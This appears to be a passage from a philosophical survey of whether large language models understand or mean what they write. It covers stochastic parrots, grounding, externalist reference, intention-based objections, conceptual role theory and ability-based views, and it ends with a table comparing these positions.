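The sceptics' term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It means a system that combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without regard to meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, quotes their warning about the "tendency of human interlocutors to impute meaning where there is none".

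The warning is sound whether or not models understand language, since people became attached even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. The claim that models have no model of the world is too strong if it covers all networks that predict sequences, because the Othello network has one in a minimal sense. Researchers still dispute whether a model can intend to communicate.

### Surrounding text and the speaker's situation

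In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes a word's co-text, the text around it, from its context, which also includes the speaker's situation and behaviour. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, often depending on the situation. Durt argues that language models don't understand because they compute only with co-text.

Durt disputes an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows part of what the word means. Manning concludes that models also learn meanings when they learn how words are connected. Durt answers that the description helps only people who already know some of the words in it. A person who knew every relation among the characters in a Chinese book, and nothing else, would still not understand the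 book.

That last claim is an intuition, and Manning could reject it. No person has ever known all those relations, so nobody can report what knowing them is like. Durt also asks how far co-text can make up for missing context, which researchers can investigate. He thinks it can do so remarkably well, because people wrote the text in real situations and its patterns reflect those situations. The tests of irony fit this answer, since the best model did very well on written scenarios, which describe the situation in words. A transcript would leave out a speaker's tone or raised eyebrow.

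### What a learner can get from text alone

Bender and Koller also consider a model trained on a large amount of code in the programming language Java, without a record of what any program does when it runs. They argue that it could not learn to execute programs. But real code often includes tests, such as these two lines in Python:

x = 3

assert x == 3

The second line states that x equals 3, which is a clue to what the first line does. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide partial grounding, if the learner can recognise and interpret them.

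Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could gain from assertions like this. In their idealised set-up, the learner can ask whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ, and always gets the right answer:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

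After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program must then tell from two representations alone whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

According to the first theorem, this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property called strong transparency. In the proof, the learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the expression, then uses that string's position as the representation. In a language of sums, "2+2" and "1+3" have the same first match, so they get the same representation.

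In their second theorem, Merrill and colleagues prove that the task can be impossible without strong transparency. They construct a family of languages in which the function leq() checks whether a number n, written in the program, is below a hidden limit m. The limit differs between languages and may be infinite. The learner has to find out when leq() has the same value as True. Suppose it asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit an infinite limit, but they also fit a limit of 501, which would make leq() false at n = 501. After any finite number of yes answers, the limit could still be either finite or infinite.

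The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner must be right in every context, so one mistake counts as failure. People who understand a language also make mistakes.
- There is no upper bound on n. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 questions would be enough, because each could halve the range of possible limits.
- An expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. The meaning of "that" in English often depends on what the speaker is pointing at, which Merrill and colleagues expect to make learning harder.
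- The answers to the learner's questions are always true, whereas real text contains errors and lies.

The theorem shows that some facts about meaning can't be recovered from this kind of evidence. A person limited to the same questions would fail too, so it doesn't show a difference between people and machines. Merrill and colleagues suspect that a similar limit applies to natural language, but say they haven't proved it.

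*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea by training models like GPT-2 on expressions in a simple logical language. The models learned to evaluate and compare the expressions when the language was strongly transparent, and did much worse when it wasn't. English is full of words like "she" and "bank", whose reference or sense changes with the context. Leading models nevertheless choose the right dictionary sense about 95% of the time, so a model can fail at perfect emulation and still do very well in practice.

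### The fallacy about the training objective

A much shorter argument is that a model only predicts tokens, because developers trained it to do that. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, discusses a version by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. In Shanahan's version, a user who types "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text, and it is wrong to add that the model knows any geography.

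Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but that doesn't mean reproducing is all people do. Similarly, training rewarded the Gemma models for predicting verbs, and they learned to represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

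Pointing out the fallacy shows only that we can't tell from the training objective whether a model understands anything without also examining the trained model. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, which is about what the training data lacks, so anyone who rejects that argument has to challenge one of its steps.

### Words that refer through their history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, challenge the second step, that the training text contains only expressions. They imagine that ants in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

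Luke's only information about Peano comes from one short article that made the same mistake. He has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This view, externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

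If externalism is right, the words in a training corpus have connections to the world whether or not the model can detect them. A model's "Peano" could then refer to Peano as Luke's does, provided the model counts as a member of the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open, but they offer another thought experiment in favour of membership. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen. When he writes about Peano, most people would probably agree that he refers to Peano. However, Izzy is human and also writes "Get me out of here!", so people may be responding to his evident wishes and not to the history of his words.

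Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model understands what its sentences say. Luke refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing about him, and an octopus that wrote "coconut" could refer to coconuts in the same way and still be unable to recognise one. The argument does support the claim that a model's sentences can be true or false, which matters to anyone who relies on them.

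### Whether reference needs an intention

Kripke added the condition that, to borrow a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning only if their producer has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. They accept that readers can still gain true beliefs from the output.

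The strength of this objection depends on what the intention requires. If speakers had to think explicitly about their speech community, small children could not refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider a minimal, implicit intention to use words as the community does, and regard it as an open question whether models can have one.

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He points out that Kripke's condition may require only that a speaker does not intend to change a name's reference. A model without mental states would meet this condition, unlike the owner of the aardvark. As Millière and Buckner summarise his answer, developers build models to reproduce the patterns in human text, and this design keeps the use of names continuous, as a speaker's intention normally would. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a 2025 reply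 to Koch, calls this strategy needlessly controversial.

Pepp (2025) drops the condition entirely in *Reference without intentions in large language models*. According to Millière and Buckner, she uses children's speech and cases of involuntary reference to argue that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first develops a similar view, that a model is a cultural technology like a library. If a page of a biography falls into a photocopier by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Its meaning is derivative, because it depends on an author who meant something.

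A model also writes sentences that nobody wrote before, so copying can't be the whole explanation. A program that picked words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald don't count this as a meaningful sentence. They think a language model is different because its output depends on whether its training text makes sense. A model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. A language model's new sentences can therefore get their meaning from human text, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions.

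New names are harder to explain as inheriting their reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", whose execution and role in the French Revolution point to Robespierre. The training text presumably never used this name for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. The user's intention might give the name its reference, but the answer would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald see similar problems with relying on developers or human raters. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, but it is hard to explain on this view why words that the wind blows into the sand have no meaning.

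A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well enough. An apple's "desire" to fall fails this test because gravity explains the fall at least as simply and predicts it more accurately. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should count the invented names as evidence that models have intentions. They present only this example and propose one other task, and they say more work is needed to show how reliably models do this.

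### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject step 1 of Bender and Koller's argument. "Justice" has no object to point to and a "perpetual motion machine" can't exist, but both expressions have meanings. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the objects it refers to. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants use. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

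Piantadosi and Hill also reject step 3. People with these concepts wrote the training text, so it contains evidence of how the concepts relate, much as the moon's motion contains evidence about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have everything people mean by a word. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but "water" meant something to people before they knew it was H₂O.

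Twin Earth is a problem for this theory. People on the two planets connect "water" with the same other concepts but use it to refer to different substances, so conceptual roles alone don't determine what a word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is only one optional part of meaning, but they would still have to explain why "There is water in this glass" is true on one planet and false on the other.

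Millière and Buckner list further objections. If every relation contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about stamps could change the meaning of every word a person knows. Ned Block, a leading defender of the theory, questioned whether a conceptual role is the content of a concept or merely helps to determine it. His version also included connections to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. It is also unclear whether statistical associations between words amount to the inferences that the theory requires.

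Researchers can partly test that last point with entailments like those about poodles and dogs, and with tasks that require a model to use a concept. GPT-4o could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't follow it, so it had only part of that concept's role. Colour words are more favourable evidence. Piantadosi and Hill cite one study in which a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of human colour perception, and another in which a few examples were enough to match this structure to actual colours. An octopus with such a structure might need to see only a few objects to pick out the coconut.

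### Understanding as what a system can do

Another response is to judge a system by what it does with language. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton examines the argument that models can't be competent in a language because competence requires communicative intentions. On the usual definition, from the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker with such an intention intends to produce a response, intends the audience to recognise this, and intends that recognition to help bring the response about. Leighton objects that a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" has no such layered intention, and that the words "I now pronounce you…" get much of their force from the speaker's office and the ceremony.

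Leighton concludes that models already take part in language in a limited sense, because people can draw conclusions from their statements, challenge them and get a correction. But a model isn't accountable for what it states in the way that a person who makes a promise or a claim is. Responding to correction is important to this argument. If being useful to a reader were enough, a barometer would also take part in language, because people can learn from it that rain is coming.

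Van Dijk takes a related, pragmatic view. We can't observe understanding directly in other people either. We attribute it to them because this helps us predict what they will do, and we could attribute it to models where it helps in the same way. Whether a model understands would then be a matter of degree and depend on the task. Saying that a model understands German is useful if it leads users to expect good translations, but harmful if it leads them to rely on the model where it fails and a German speaker wouldn't.

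Critics of such views worry about machines like Block's, which only look up their answers. Someone who shares that worry can add a condition about how the system gets its answers, but then has to examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

### Post-training, images and tools

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument doesn't cover current chatbots. They accept that a system could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. The question for current models is therefore which of their additional training data do this.

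Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that human feedback during post-training can provide grounding. Raters prefer accurate answers, so training selects internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. These states then have the function of representing the world, even if the model never processes an image. Lederman and Mahowald object that base models also seem to write meaningful text. This is a fair objection to the claim that meaning begins with post-training, but a base model could produce the same sentence without its internal states having the function of representing the world.

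**Images.** Another of Bender and Koller's tests was to show a text-trained model a photograph and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping, which they chose because such a model could not answer. Current models can answer many questions about pictures, although visual perception accounted for most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues. Durt maintains that a model still only transforms symbols, even when they represent a picture. However, the numbers a model computes from a photograph depend on what was in front of the camera, the kind of connection the dictionary lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider images neither necessary nor sufficient, because their criterion is what training selected the internal states to do.

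An agent that uses tools, for example by running a program and reading the error message, gets a response from something other than text written by people. This meets the objection about Java and partly supplies the perception and action in Block's theory. It may also bear on intentions. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Some systems built on language models arguably qualify. But Butlin requires more for desires, including an integrated set of goals acquired through learning, and most of these systems pursue goals that their designers gave them.

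These additions therefore weaken the argument from grounding more than the argument from intentions, and they hardly affect the claim that a word's history determines what it refers to. The table shows what each position implies for current chatbots and what could change that conclusion.

| Position | Verdict on current chatbots | What counts as evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
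| Meaning requires grounding | No for text-only training, open for models with images, feedback or tools | Training data that connect words with things or with speakers' intents | For text-only models, proof that text already contains enough of these connections |
| Meaning depends on the speaker's wider situation | They don't understand, but surrounding text makes up for much of what is missing | Whether the system itself takes part in the situations in which people use words | A system that relates words to those situations without a human interpreter |
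| Words need a producer with intentions | Their output has no meaning of its own | Mental states of the kind that speakers have | Good reason to attribute intentions to models, or to think that reference doesn't need them |
| Words refer through a history of use | Their words can refer, which leaves understanding open | A chain of use from the object through human text to the model | Good reason to exclude models from the chain |
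| Intentions are whatever best explains behaviour | There is some evidence that they have intentions | Behaviour such as inventing a name and using it consistently | An equally simple explanation that predicts the behaviour better |
| Meaning lies in relations among concepts | They grasp part of what people mean | Internal relations and inferences that resemble people's | Inferences that fail across many concepts, or internal relations unlike people's |
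| Understanding is an ability | They understand to a degree that varies with the task | Reliable success on new cases, and suitable responses to correction | Failures when the wording or the case changes but the skill required doesn't |
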